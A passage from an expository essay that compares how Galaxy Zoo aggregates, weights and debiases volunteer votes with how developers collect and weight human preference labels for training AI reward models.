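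These speed-ups apply to one question with two answers. They also depended on 3,496 galaxies with expert labels, and SWAP processed the votes on those galaxies first. The accuracy figures measure agreement with the old votes, which are also noisy. In about 69 per cent of the disagreements, between 40 and 60 per cent of the old votes were for "featured", so a different group of volunteers might have reversed the majority.

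Preference data pose a more basic difficulty. SWAP's probability is its confidence that a galaxy is featured, not an estimate of the share of people who would say so. A retired galaxy might have a probability of 0.99 even though a quarter of all volunteers would disagree. That is fine if the galaxy has a right answer and the minority is wrong, but a developer who wants to know how people divide over two responses would lose that information. SWAP would also use the most votes on pairs that divide people evenly, because no number of votes would settle them. Most of the galaxies it failed to retire had around 60 per cent of votes for "smooth".

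### Choosing the most useful galaxies

Active learning saves votes in a different way, by using a network to select which galaxies people should label. Picking the galaxies whose predictions are least certain can waste votes. Some of those predictions may be uncertain because the image itself is ambiguous, and then more votes would only confirm that people disagree.

Walmsley, Smith and colleagues therefore looked for galaxies on which different versions of a network confidently disagree. They made the versions by switching off random parts of one trained network, a technique called dropout. Given an image x, a version with weights w predicts f^w(x), the probability that a typical volunteer will choose a certain answer. This gives a probability for every possible vote count k out of N, written Bin(k | f^w(x), N). The rule picks the images with the highest mutual information, which is how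 much the votes are expected to reveal about the right weights:

I[k, w] = H[⟨Bin(k | f^w(x), N)⟩] − ⟨H[Bin(k | f^w(x), N)]⟩

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the angle brackets mean an average over the versions. The first term is the uncertainty of the versions' averaged prediction. The second is the average of the versions' individual uncertainties.

The simplest case has one vote and two versions. If one version predicts a 90 per cent chance of "featured" and the other 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each version's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the vote is worth the difference, 0.53 bits. At least one of the versions must be wrong, and the vote helps to show which. If both versions predict 50 per cent, the average and the individual predictions all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the vote is worth nothing.

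The team tested the rule on old Galaxy Zoo 2 votes. For the "smooth or featured" question, they began with 256 random galaxies and added 128 at a time, either at random or by the rule. At best, the rule let the network reach the same accuracy with 60 per cent fewer galaxies (256 added galaxies instead of 640 random ones). For bars, the largest reduction was about 35 per cent (1,280 instead of 2,048). The rule gave better accuracy than random selection in every run, but the two methods had reached similar accuracy by about 3,000 galaxies for the first question and 6,000 for bars, perhaps because the network was too small to learn more.

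In June 2019 the team began using the method on the live website. In each round, the network ranked 32,768 random galaxies and the team uploaded the top 1,000 for 40 votes each, while galaxies not selected this way needed only about five. The team searched only a random subset partly because the galaxies with the highest scores were often too strange to learn from. Each round took volunteers one to four weeks, and the method covered 6,939 galaxies in total.

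*Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* reports that active learning was complex to implement and came with "no guarantee - or even clear final measurement - of an improvement in model performance". It also made the catalogue harder to use. The galaxies chosen for extra votes were far more likely to have features than random ones, and slightly larger, so anyone who selects galaxies with many votes gets an unrepresentative sample. The catalogue flags the chosen galaxies so that astronomers can leave them out.

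Mike Walmsley was more positive in a later post on the project's blog, writing that the scheme "worked well" and had helped to train a better network. But he gave no measurement, so the paper's conclusion should carry more weight. He also introduced a much simpler rule, under which the website would skip any galaxy if the network was 90 per cent confident that fewer than 2 out of 10 volunteers would click "featured". The reason for the change was that volunteers had voted as many as 90 per cent of the latest galaxies "smooth" or "problem".

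The selection problem would carry over to AI feedback. If people judge only pairs on which reward models disagree, they will probably agree less often than they would on ordinary pairs, and the reward model will look worse in testing than it is. A developer would need to set aside a random sample of pairs for measurement.

### Five votes for training, 25 for testing

For the Euclid space telescope, the team cut the number of votes for nearly every galaxy. Walmsley, Huertas-Company and colleagues (2025), in *Euclid Quick Data Release (Q1)*, report that 9,976 volunteers labelled about 114,000 galaxies. About 110,000 of these were to get five votes each. Another 3,500, chosen at random, were to get 25 so that the team could measure the network's accuracy.

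The first group needed 550,000 classifications, which would have covered only 13,750 galaxies at 40 votes each. The telescope should eventually show detailed shapes for around 100 million galaxies, and volunteers can look at no more than a few per cent of them. Few astronomers will ever use the votes directly, so the votes are mainly for training the network. The team expected that training on more kinds of galaxy would help the network more than the extra noise from fewer votes per galaxy would hurt it, but did not test this by also training on fewer galaxies with more votes each.

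Test galaxies need more votes because noise in the test labels makes a good network appear less accurate than it is. To measure this effect, the team simulated a perfect model by drawing 25 new votes for each test galaxy from its observed vote fraction. When the original votes were almost evenly split, the new majority often differed from the original one, so even this model did not get a perfect score. *Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn* (2025) tested its network on galaxies with votes from at least 40 volunteers each.

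Dorner and Hardt prove in *Don't Label Twice* (2024) that the best way to find the better of two yes-or-no classifiers on a fixed budget is to label more test items once each, rather than fewer items several times. Choosing between two reward models on their accuracy is a similar problem. But checking whether a reward model is right to predict a 75 per cent preference for a particular pair requires many votes on that pair.

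### Asking people how sure they are

A project could also get more information from each person. Galaxy Zoo has announced a trial in which volunteers move sliders instead of pressing buttons. Someone who thinks a galaxy probably has a strong bar can put most of their confidence on "strong" and a little on "weak". Zooniverse's *Not Galaxy Zoo Statistics* lists the trial's target as 10 classifications for each of 709 images. The team does not appear to have published any results.

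Developers of language models already collect something similar. For Llama 2, Meta had annotators choose between two responses and mark their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure). Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with the annotator on 81 per cent of the "significantly better" pairs, but on only 55 per cent of the "negligibly better or unsure" pairs. An annotator's stated strength of preference is therefore informative, but it can't replace a vote fraction. Two people may each be certain and choose opposite responses, and a rating from only one of them would not reveal their disagreement.

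### What one label per pair hides

In the best-known preference datasets, most pairs have one label. OpenAI collected comparisons from about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor because of the cost. A contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. All 36 come from one person's reading of one prompt, so they are not independent votes. With so few contractors, any one person's habits could also affect a large part of the dataset.

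People who judge the same pair of outputs often disagree. The contractors whose labels trained InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, and a separate group of contractors agreed 77 per cent of the time. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that crowdworkers judging Anthropic's early assistant agreed with the company's researchers only about 63 per cent of the time. Carelessness can't explain all of this disagreement, since OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time when they compared summaries for the earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020).

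An average agreement rate conceals how the disagreement is distributed. If a fraction p of people prefer response A, two randomly chosen people agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement rate of 73 per cent would result if every pair had a clear favourite, with people splitting about 84 to 16. It would also result if everyone agreed on 46 per cent of the pairs and split evenly on the other 54 per cent, which would make the labels on those pairs random. The two cases look the same in a dataset with one label per pair, or in a small sample of pairs with two labels each. To tell them apart, a developer needs several votes on at least some of the pairs.

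Single labels also make it hard to check an individual record. If 30 out of 40 people would prefer A, a single annotator will choose B a quarter of the time. The record will then list A as the loser, with no sign that most people would disagree.

Some newer datasets use more annotators per item. For Nvidia's HelpSteer2, at least three annotators rated each response, and the developers added more when the first three disagreed too much (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *HelpSteer2*). This resembles SWAP's idea of collecting extra votes on difficult items. But even five votes leave a standard error of 0.22 on an evenly split pair, so they can show that a label is doubtful but can't measure the split precisely.

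### A thousand pairs or forty thousand

A developer who can afford 40,000 votes could buy 40 votes on each of 1,000 pairs of responses, or one vote on each of 40,000 pairs. The first plan is clearly better for recording how people judge particular items, which is the purpose of a Galaxy Zoo catalogue. But a reward model has to judge responses that nobody has labelled, so covering more pairs gives the second plan a large advantage.

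A simple calculation shows the size of that advantage. Suppose the developer wants to know how often people prefer the longer of two responses. The average is 50 per cent, but it varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.3. For n pairs with N votes each, the error in the estimated average is

√(0.09/n + 0.16/(nN))

The first term comes from having only some of the possible pairs, and the second from having only some of the possible voters. The error is about 0.0097 with 1,000 pairs and 40 votes each, but 0.0025, about a quarter as large, with 40,000 pairs and one vote each. Both plans use 40,000 votes, so the second term is the same, but having 40 times as many pairs makes the first term much smaller.

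A reward model can average votes in a similar way. It can learn that people prefer a certain kind of answer three times out of four without 40 votes on any one pair, if it sees many similar pairs with one label each and three quarters of those labels favour that kind of answer. This fails when a kind of answer is rare, or when the model memorises individual labels instead of learning what they have in common.

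Research on other tasks mostly supports spreading votes across more items. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2018), Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar show that labelling many items once works better than labelling fewer items several times, provided that the annotators are reliable enough. They tested their method on images, with simulated and real annotators. When annotators are less reliable, repeated labels can work better. Agreement of 63 per cent on preference data is low enough to make this a concern, although people can disagree over taste without being unreliable.

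For reward models, there seems to be no clean experiment that fixes the total number of votes and varies only the number per item. HelpSteer2 offers suggestive evidence for collecting more votes per item. It has only about 10,000 pairs, far fewer than many preference datasets, yet in June 2024 a reward model trained on it had the highest score on RewardBench, a standard test. But its developers also screened and trained their annotators, asked about five separate qualities and used a large base model, so the extra votes may not explain the score.

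A mixture like Euclid's looks more sensible than either extreme. Most pairs could get one vote, or a few, for training. A random sample could get 25 or 40, so that the developer can measure how often people disagree and whether the reward model predicts the disagreement.

### Which comparisons people should see

Developers can also choose which pairs to send to people. In *Reviving the Classics* (2025), Shen, Sun and Ton use methods from the statistical design of experiments to pick comparisons for training reward models. Their rule favours a varied set of responses and pairs whose scores differ moderately. An annotator's choice is predictable when one response is far better and nearly random when the two are very similar, so neither kind of pair teaches the model much. The rule performed well with several language models and datasets. But these tests, like the first Galaxy Zoo study, used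 existing data, and Galaxy Zoo's gains became hard to detect once the method went live.

Other methods divide the work between people and AI judges. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system that predicts which pairs would benefit most from a human label and sends the rest to a language model. Reward models trained on this mixture were better than those trained on human or AI labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns, which suggests that the hardest items are not always the best use of people's time.

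The largest example is *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight reward models from the Chinese company Skywork AI. The developers gathered 40 million preference pairs and trained the models on 26 million of them. People could not have checked them all, so they worked on a much smaller set. They could use search engines and AI assistants to verify which response was better, but could not let the AI decide. Language models then labelled other pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as a guide. After each round of training, the developers looked for pairs where the reward model's choice differed from the human label, and collected more like them.

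Once this process had produced a good reward model, the developers stopped using human judges. They used that model and another, trained only on human-verified pairs, to check the remaining millions of labels and filter out inconsistent ones. The final models led on seven reward model benchmarks. An early experiment suggests that careful selection mattered more than the number of pairs. Training on about 290,000 pairs, 1.8 per cent of the data at that stage, was enough to beat the best earlier reward models, including much larger ones.

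Unlike Galaxy Zoo's volunteers, who vote quickly, Skywork's annotators made slow, researched judgements on a small share of the pairs, and software extended those judgements to the rest. This suits pairs in which one response is demonstrably better, because a search can uncover a factual error that 40 quick votes might miss. It suits matters of taste less well. When people really disagree about which response is better, a consistency check will either discard the pair or keep it with a single winner, so the data won't show that they disagreed.

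## Giving some annotators less weight

Galaxy Zoo 2 used consistency weighting to limit the influence of careless volunteers, who tend to disagree with the consensus. Applied to preference data, the same method could also reduce the influence of careful people with unusual tastes, because they repeatedly disagree with the consensus too.

### The Galaxy Zoo 2 rule

The calculation that Willett and colleagues describe needs nothing except the votes:

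1. Calculate the vote fraction for every answer to every question, with all volunteers counting equally.
2. Score each vote by how well it matches the other votes on that galaxy. The answer that the volunteer chose contributes its vote fraction, f. Each answer that she did not choose contributes 1 − f. The average of these numbers is the consistency of the vote.
3. Average the consistency of all her votes to get her overall consistency, κ.
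4. Give her the weight min(1, (κ/0.6)^8.5).
5. Recalculate the vote fractions with these weights, and go back to step 2. The team made three passes, and the last two gave almost identical results.

Willett and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a question that has three answers, a, b and c, and vote fractions of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Vote | Calculation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| a | (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3 | 0.8 |
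| b | (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.9)/3 | 0.467 |
| c | (0.3 + 0.8 + 0.1)/3 | 0.4 |

A volunteer with an overall consistency of 0.6 or more counts as one full vote, the maximum. Below 0.6 the weight drops steeply, to 0.48 at a consistency of 0.55, 0.21 at 0.5 and 0.03 at 0.4. The team chose this formula after seeing how the scores were distributed, so that it would affect only the lowest scorers. Because the 0.6 threshold was chosen to suit Galaxy Zoo 2, it may not suit other projects.

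One reason is that the score depends on how many answers a question has. Suppose one volunteer disagrees with a large, otherwise unanimous crowd. On a question with two answers, her consistency is close to 0. On the question about the number of spiral arms, which has six answers, it is about 4/6, or 0.67, because she gets credit for the four answers that she and everyone else rejected. If she scored 0.67 every time, she would still keep full weight. Most preference data offer only two answers, so a vote's consistency is the fraction of votes its answer received, and the rule penalizes disagreement most.

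The threshold would also reduce the weight of many ordinary annotators. On two-way comparisons, the average consistency is roughly the rate at which people agree. If annotators agreed with one another only 63 per cent of the time, which is how often Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers, the average would be about 0.63, barely above the level at which annotators start to be given less weight. With a single label per pair, the rule has no effect, because each annotator is compared only with themselves and so has a consistency of 1.

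### The volunteers who clicked "artifact"

In Galaxy Zoo 2 the weights made little difference. About 95 per cent of volunteers kept full weight, and about 1 per cent had a weight below 0.01. Walmsley and colleagues report in *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* that the mean change in a vote fraction was 0.0032. For 94.8 per cent of galaxies, no vote fraction changed by more than 0.1. The volunteers with the lowest weights had classified fewer than ten galaxies on average, so they had little influence even before the weighting. Willett and colleagues could not tell whether people become more accurate with practice or whether inconsistent people give up early.

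Most of the change that did occur came from the few volunteers who chose "star or artifact" to skip to the next galaxy, some of them every time. Walmsley and colleagues suspect that these volunteers mainly wanted to see a lot of galaxies.

For later campaigns, the team discarded the votes of anyone who had classified at least 150 galaxies and called more than half of them artifacts, when the true share should be below a tenth. In the two campaigns that ran between 2015 and 2017, this removed 643 people, who were 1.1 per cent of volunteers but had supplied 11 per cent of the classifications, or about 750 each. In the next campaign, it removed 543 people, who had supplied 5.3 per cent. The paper gives these 543 as 0.03 per cent of the volunteers, which must be a misprint, since it would mean that 1.8 million people took part. The team also looked for other groups of volunteers who shared unusual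 voting habits, and found no strong evidence of any.

*Galaxy Zoo: Cosmic Dawn* dropped weighting. Volunteers who chose "star, artifact or bad zoom" had to answer a further question about which of the three it was. The team had added the question to learn more about faulty images, but it also removed the shortcut, and they found no cases of the old behaviour. Weighting would have reduced the influence of only 0.8 per cent of logged-in volunteers, and it could not have covered the 26 per cent of classifications that came from people who had not logged in.

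A developer can apply the same lesson to preference data before calculating any weights. If pressing "both are bad" lets annotators skip the extra questions that follow every other choice, careless annotators will probably press it.

### When the dissenters were right

These results don't show whether weighting makes the answers more accurate, because the Galaxy Zoo team measured only how much the vote fractions changed. Bellhouse, Jaffé and colleagues (2026), in *Fishing for Jellyfish Galaxies*, compared two weighting schemes against expert judgements. A jellyfish galaxy is falling into a galaxy cluster so fast that the cluster's thin gas strips away the galaxy's own gas, which trails behind it like tentacles. About ten Zooniverse volunteers checked each of 49,703 galaxies for signs of this stripping.

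Experts on the team separately classified all 403 galaxies in one cluster. The researchers then measured purity, the share of the volunteers' jellyfish candidates that the experts agreed with, and completeness, the share of the experts' jellyfish that the volunteers found.

Halving the weight of anyone who had classified fewer than ten galaxies raised both measures by 0.03, but this gain almost disappeared once the researchers tuned the vote fractions a candidate needed. Reducing the weight of people who often disagreed with the majority made both measures slightly worse. Bellhouse and colleagues think this happened because only a minority of volunteers can recognise the less obvious jellyfish galaxies. Those volunteers would disagree with the majority more often, so their votes would count for less. The researchers kept the rule about newcomers and dropped the one about disagreement.

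The differences were small and came from a single cluster, and the explanation is likely but not certain. The result is still evidence against using agreement to measure skill on difficult items. Bellhouse and colleagues had already tried to be fair to dissenters by counting disagreements only when more than two thirds of the votes went to one answer. Expertise may be just as rare among people who judge AI outputs. If one annotator in ten notices that a fluent medical answer recommends a dangerous dose, a consensus rule treats her disagreement as an error.

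### An error table for each annotator

Consistency weighting describes each annotator with one number. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more detailed model that gives each annotator a table of error rates. It assumes that every item has a true but unrecorded answer. For a choice between responses A and B, the table's four entries show how often she picks each response when A is truly better and how often she picks each when B is truly better.

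With the true answers, a developer could fill in these tables by counting. With the tables, the developer could work out the most likely true answers. Having neither, the developer starts with a guess and alternates:

1. Take the vote fractions as the initial probabilities that each answer is true.
2. Fill in every annotator's table by counting votes, with each item counted in proportion to those probabilities.
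3. Use the tables to recalculate the probabilities. The probability that A is truly better is proportional to the overall share of items on which A is better, multiplied by the chance that each annotator would then have voted as she did.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

No round can make the recorded votes less probable under the model, but the process may settle on a solution that is not the best one.

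Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cy judge five pairs of responses, except that Ben misses the last one.

| Pair | Ana | Ben | Cy | Probability that A is better, at the start | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 2 | A | A | B | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 3 | B | B | A | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 4 | B | B | B | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 5 | A | – | B | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The starting probabilities add up to 2.5, so we expect A to be better on 2.5 of the five pairs. Ana said A on pairs 1, 2 and 5, whose probabilities add up to 2.17. Her estimated chance of saying A when A is better is therefore 2.17/2.5, or 0.87. By the same method, her chance of saying A when B is better is 0.33. Cy's chance of saying B is 0.47 when A is better and 0.73 when B is better.

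For pair 5, the two possibilities therefore compare as follows:

- A is better: 0.5 × 0.87 × 0.47 = 0.20
- B is better: 0.5 × 0.33 × 0.73 = 0.12

The probability that A is better is 0.20/(0.20 + 0.12), or 0.62. A second round raises it to 0.82. The tie on pair 5 has become a fairly confident win for A without any new votes. Ana's advantage over Cy comes entirely from pairs 2 and 3, where Ben sided with her.

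The model relies heavily on annotators making independent errors. If Ana and Ben shared a habit, such as preferring longer responses, the tables would record it as accuracy. SWAP, the Galaxy Zoo program that retired easy galaxies early, avoided some of this risk by judging volunteers on galaxies that experts had already classified.

An error table can also use votes from annotators whom consistency weighting would discard. An annotator who misread the instructions, for example, may nearly always pick the worse option, whether that is A or B. Her vote for B is then good evidence that A is better.

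### Reliability estimates for preference data

When five annotators compare two responses, standard training treats a 3 to 2 vote the same as a 5 to 0 vote. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a method that separates the two cases. The method fits Dawid and Skene's model with three possible answers (A, B or a tie) and discards every pair whose most likely true answer is a tie. The remaining pairs count for more in training if reliable annotators agreed on them, although even an evenly split pair keeps a weight of 0.5.

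The researchers trained two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on two datasets, using direct preference optimisation and two similar methods. They measured how often the trained models' responses beat those of older versions of GPT-4. The new method improved 32 of the 36 results. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on difficult prompts from 43.7 to 46.6 per cent when the model was trained with direct preference optimisation on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. When they removed the reliability estimates and kept only the extra weight for agreement, the win rate was 42.5 per cent, slightly worse than with ordinary training.

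It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from identifying unreliable people. The method classed 29 per cent of the MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12 per cent for a simple combination of the votes, so it discarded many more contested pairs. Simply dropping the pairs that annotators said they were least confident about raised the win rate to 45.2 per cent, about half of the full gain. The other dataset, drawn from HelpSteer2, does not record who made each judgement, so the researchers treated everyone listed first as one annotator, everyone listed second as another, and so on. The results mostly still improved. As the researchers argue, differences between the positions may carry some information, but part of the gain could come from discarding contested pairs.

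In MultiPref, most annotators had reliability scores between 0.5 and 0.8. The few who scored below 0.4 had mostly labelled too little for their scores to be meaningful, so a developer who dismissed them would be punishing people for doing little work.

Dawid and Skene's method needs several people to judge the same items, which most preference datasets lack. Another approach adds a number for each annotator to the Bradley–Terry model:

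P(annotator k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_k (r(A) − r(B))))

The number α_k, which researchers often call rationality, measures how closely annotator k's choices follow the scores. If A scores 1.1 more than B, an annotator with α = 1 prefers A with probability 0.75, as in the standard model. With α = 2 the probability is 0.90, with α = 0 it is 0.50 because the annotator chooses at random, and with α = −1 it is 0.25. Training adjusts the reward model and all the α values together. Because everyone's labels train the same reward model, annotators can label different pairs.

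Some versions do not allow α to fall below zero, so they can ignore a contrary annotator's labels but not reverse them. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) allows negative values, which in effect reverse the labels of anyone who consistently chooses the worse option. Its experiments used simulated robots and simulated annotators. In one task for a robot arm, three annotators were reliable and the fourth reversed every choice. The robot trained with this method succeeded about 85 per cent of the time, while one trained with equal weights almost never did. A contrary annotator was usually more useful than a random one. In a walking task with only 500 comparisons, replacing one of three random annotators with a contrary one raised the final score from 263 to 533.

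It is hard to tell which annotators are contrary. If every score and every α changes sign, the formula predicts the same choices, so the data fit both versions equally well. Hosseini and colleagues start by trusting all annotators equally, so the larger group determines which sign the scores take. The scores came out the right way round in all 200 test runs with three reliable annotators and one contrary one, but reversed in every run with one reliable annotator and three contrary ones. The researchers warn that where people legitimately hold different values, the method could override a valid minority preference.

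Chatbot users are harder still to check, since each user judges responses to their own prompt and nobody else sees the same pair. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes generating one response with a stronger model and the other with a weaker one. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's response 74 per cent of the time, an attentive user should choose it about 37 times in 50 comparisons, and someone clicking at random about 25 times. The method estimates each user's attentiveness from this count, without using the text of the prompts or responses.

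Cai and Li tested the idea on 400 simulated users. Keeping only the 80 per cent who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate over its starting point by 1 to 6 percentage points. When the two response models were equally strong, filtering did not help, because attentive and random users then make the same choices on average.

In these simulations, a single reward model made all the attentive users' choices, so every attentive user had the same taste. A real user might pay close attention and still prefer the weaker model's responses, perhaps because they are shorter. Someone who mostly asks easy questions might see little difference between the models. The method would class both users as inattentive. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking the prompts into account, which would help with users who ask easy questions but not necessarily with those who prefer short answers.

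### Why people are careless

Volunteers and paid annotators have different reasons to be careless. Bellhouse and colleagues cite earlier research that found volunteers were motivated mainly by a sense of contributing to science. They also chose a sample in which interesting galaxies would turn up often, so that people wouldn't get bored. A volunteer who gets bored can leave, and many do. Of the project's 5,286 users, 2,197 classified fewer than ten galaxies. Carelessness from boredom therefore does limited harm. The "artifact" volunteers did much more harm because they were keen to continue.

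A bored paid annotator has a reason to keep working and, if the pay is per item, a reason to hurry. A developer also usually has far fewer annotators than Galaxy Zoo has volunteers, so each careless annotator does more damage.

On the other hand, a company can supervise the people it hires. Cai and Li mention two common checks: asking questions with known answers, and repeating questions to see whether people contradict themselves. Neither works for chatbot users, who write their own prompts and gain nothing from choosing carefully.

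Supervision can also make consistency less informative. If an annotator's pay or future work depends on agreeing with colleagues, her best strategy is to guess what they will say. Her consistency will rise, but it will no longer show that she has read the responses. If she notices a subtle error, she will also have a reason not to mention it. Galaxy Zoo volunteers have no such incentive, so their agreement is better evidence than the same rate of agreement among annotators who are paid to agree.

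### A minority under the rule

Suppose 40 careful annotators compare pairs of responses. Twenty-eight prefer thorough answers and the other 12, or 30 per cent, prefer brief ones.

If the two groups disagree on every pair, each vote from the smaller group has a consistency of 0.3. Each member's weight is then (0.3/0.6)^8.5, or about 0.003, so all 12 together count for about a thirtieth of one vote. Their share of the vote falls from 30 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Anyone who saw only the weighted result would think people were almost unanimous.

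Someone who chose by coin toss on two-way comparisons would have an average consistency of 0.5 and a weight of 0.21, about 77 times the weight of a careful person in the minority. Dawid and Skene's model and negative α values would go further than ignoring the 12 and would count their votes for brief answers as evidence that the thorough answers are better.

Disagreement on every pair is an extreme case, since people who disagree about length will usually still agree that a false or unreadable response is worse. If the groups differ on one pair in five and everyone agrees on the rest, the minority's consistency is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.86, so its members keep full weight, even on the pairs where they differ from the majority.

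| Share of pairs on which the groups differ | Minority's consistency at first | Weight after one pass | Minority's share of the vote on those pairs after one pass | After three passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.86 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 0.65 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 0.58 | 0.75 | 24% | 8% |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.07 | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

The minority starts to lose weight when the groups differ on more than about 57 per cent of pairs. Beyond that point, the repeated passes make the loss much larger. Once the minority has lost some weight, its answers have smaller vote fractions, which lowers its consistency and reduces its weight further on the next pass. Galaxy Zoo 2's weights hardly changed after the second pass, but the rule affected few people in that project to begin with.

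The same rule therefore mostly removes careless votes when attentive people would agree on most of the items, as they do about whether a nearby galaxy is smooth. When attentive people differ on most of the items, it removes a viewpoint instead. This could easily happen in a dataset of political questions, or of pairs chosen because earlier annotators disagreed about them. Whether such pairs have a true answer is a separate question, as is how to combine the votes fairly if they do not.

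A developer can reduce the risk by scoring annotators only on pairs where nearly everyone agrees, then using those weights on all the pairs. The two-thirds cut-off from the jellyfish project would be too low, since it would include pairs that split 70 to 30. A 90 per cent cut-off would reduce the weight of random clickers but not of people who like brief answers. This method would not protect the rare expert who sees what nearly everyone else misses, so someone should read a sample of the low scorers' judgements before discarding them.

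Checking whether the low scorers agree with one another also helps, because people who share a preference agree more often than people who click at random. Showing annotators some pairs again with the responses in the opposite order catches those who always choose the response on the left. An annotator who picks the same response both times, and whose choices match those of other low scorers, probably has a different preference and should keep her full weight.

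## Correcting errors that most annotators share

Consistency weighting reduces the influence of a few annotators who always pick the response on the left, because they often disagree with everyone else. If most annotators favor the response on the left, they agree with one another and keep their full weight. Galaxy Zoo has had a shared bias of this kind from the start, since volunteers tend to call distant galaxies smooth.

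### Why distant galaxies look smooth

Galaxy Zoo 2 scaled every image to the size of its galaxy, so near and distant galaxies filled about the same share of the frame. But the telescope records a distant galaxy with fewer pixels and less light, so its spiral arms blur into the disk. Willett and colleagues found that votes for fine features fell as redshift increased on almost every question, most steeply on the first. They add that experts and computer programs must have the same bias to some degree, although smaller samples make it hard to measure.

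Better photographs later gave direct evidence that the images were responsible. Volunteers classified 33,124 galaxies in both Galaxy Zoo 2 and a later campaign with deeper, sharper images. Walmsley and colleagues report in *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* that where volunteers had been divided about whether a galaxy had features, the fraction who said it did typically rose by 0.13. When Walmsley's team looked at the galaxies with the largest rises, they could see arms and other details that were not visible in the old images.

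Some of the fall in the share of galaxies with features at larger distances is real, however. A telescope detects only the brightest galaxies at large distances, and many of those are giant ellipticals, which are smooth from any distance. A correction that ignored this would assign features to galaxies that have none.

### Multiplying the odds

Willett and colleagues grouped galaxies of similar brightness and physical size, then divided each group by redshift. They assumed that each group has the same mix of shapes at every distance. This is reasonable for Galaxy Zoo 2 because its galaxies are close enough that the population should have changed little over the period covered. Any difference between the near and distant galaxies in a group should then come from the images.

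The correction uses odds, here the featured fraction divided by the smooth fraction. For each group and distance, the astronomers divide the odds among the nearby galaxies by the odds among the distant ones. They then multiply each distant galaxy's own odds by the result.

Suppose volunteers judge the nearby galaxies in a group featured at odds of 1, and the distant ones at odds of 1/3. The correction factor is the ratio of these odds, which is 3. A distant galaxy with a featured fraction of 0.40 has odds of 0.40/0.60, or 2/3. Multiplying these odds by 3 gives 2, which corresponds to a corrected fraction of 2/3, or 0.67.

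| Featured fraction | Odds | Odds × 3 | Corrected fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 27 | 0.96 |

The corrected fraction always stays between 0 and 1. The correction doesn't change the fraction for a galaxy with no votes for features, because three times zero is zero.

A question with more than two answers needs a correction factor for every pair of answers, so the question about the number of spiral arms, which has six answers, needs 15. The corrected vote fraction for an answer is 1/(1 + s), where s is the sum of the corrected odds of each other answer relative to it.

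The correction depends on knowing each galaxy's distance. For 42,462 galaxies the team had only rough redshifts, with a typical error of 0.021. The correction changes in steps of 0.01, so an error of that size can lead to the wrong correction factor. A developer correcting for response length would not have this problem, because a program can count the words exactly.

### Matching whole distributions

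The Galaxy Zoo 2 correction gave distant galaxies about the right average featured fraction. But Hart, Bamford and colleagues (2016), in *Galaxy Zoo: comparing the demographics of spiral arm number*, found that too many of the corrected fractions were middling and too few were near 0 or 1. A sample of galaxies above a high threshold would therefore still have included too few distant ones. The correction also worked poorly for the number of spiral arms, where "2" took about 60 per cent of the votes and noise in that answer swamped the rarer answers.

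Hart and colleagues therefore matched the whole distribution of vote fractions:

1. Group the galaxies by brightness and size, and divide each group into slices by distance, with at least 50 galaxies in a slice.
2. Rank the galaxies in each slice by their vote fraction for an answer.
3. Give each distant galaxy the vote fraction of the nearby galaxy with the same relative rank.

In one example, a distant galaxy has a featured fraction of 0.18, higher than that of about 80 per cent of the galaxies in its slice. The nearby galaxy at the same rank has a fraction of 0.65, so the distant one is also assigned 0.65. The catalogue then lists a majority for features, although fewer than a fifth of the votes were for them.

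This method can overcorrect. Each slice covers a range of distances, so its nearer galaxies, which already show more detail, receive a correction meant for the whole slice. Hart and colleagues also tried fitting smooth curves instead of using slices, and kept whichever version came closer to the nearby galaxies. In *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS*, which used slices, the correction worked for most questions but went too far for "smooth or featured" and for the size of the bulge. Distant galaxies came out as more featured than nearby ones, reversing the original trend.

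Walmsley and colleagues advise astronomers to use the corrected fractions only for populations of galaxies. For a single galaxy, the right value probably lies between the original and the corrected fraction, and the catalogue gives no error bars for the correction. A developer who put a corrected label on every pair of responses would be relying on individual corrected values, although training on many pairs would average out some of the errors.

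### Testing with mirror images

Astronomers can test for a bias more directly by altering an image when they know how the alteration should affect the answer.

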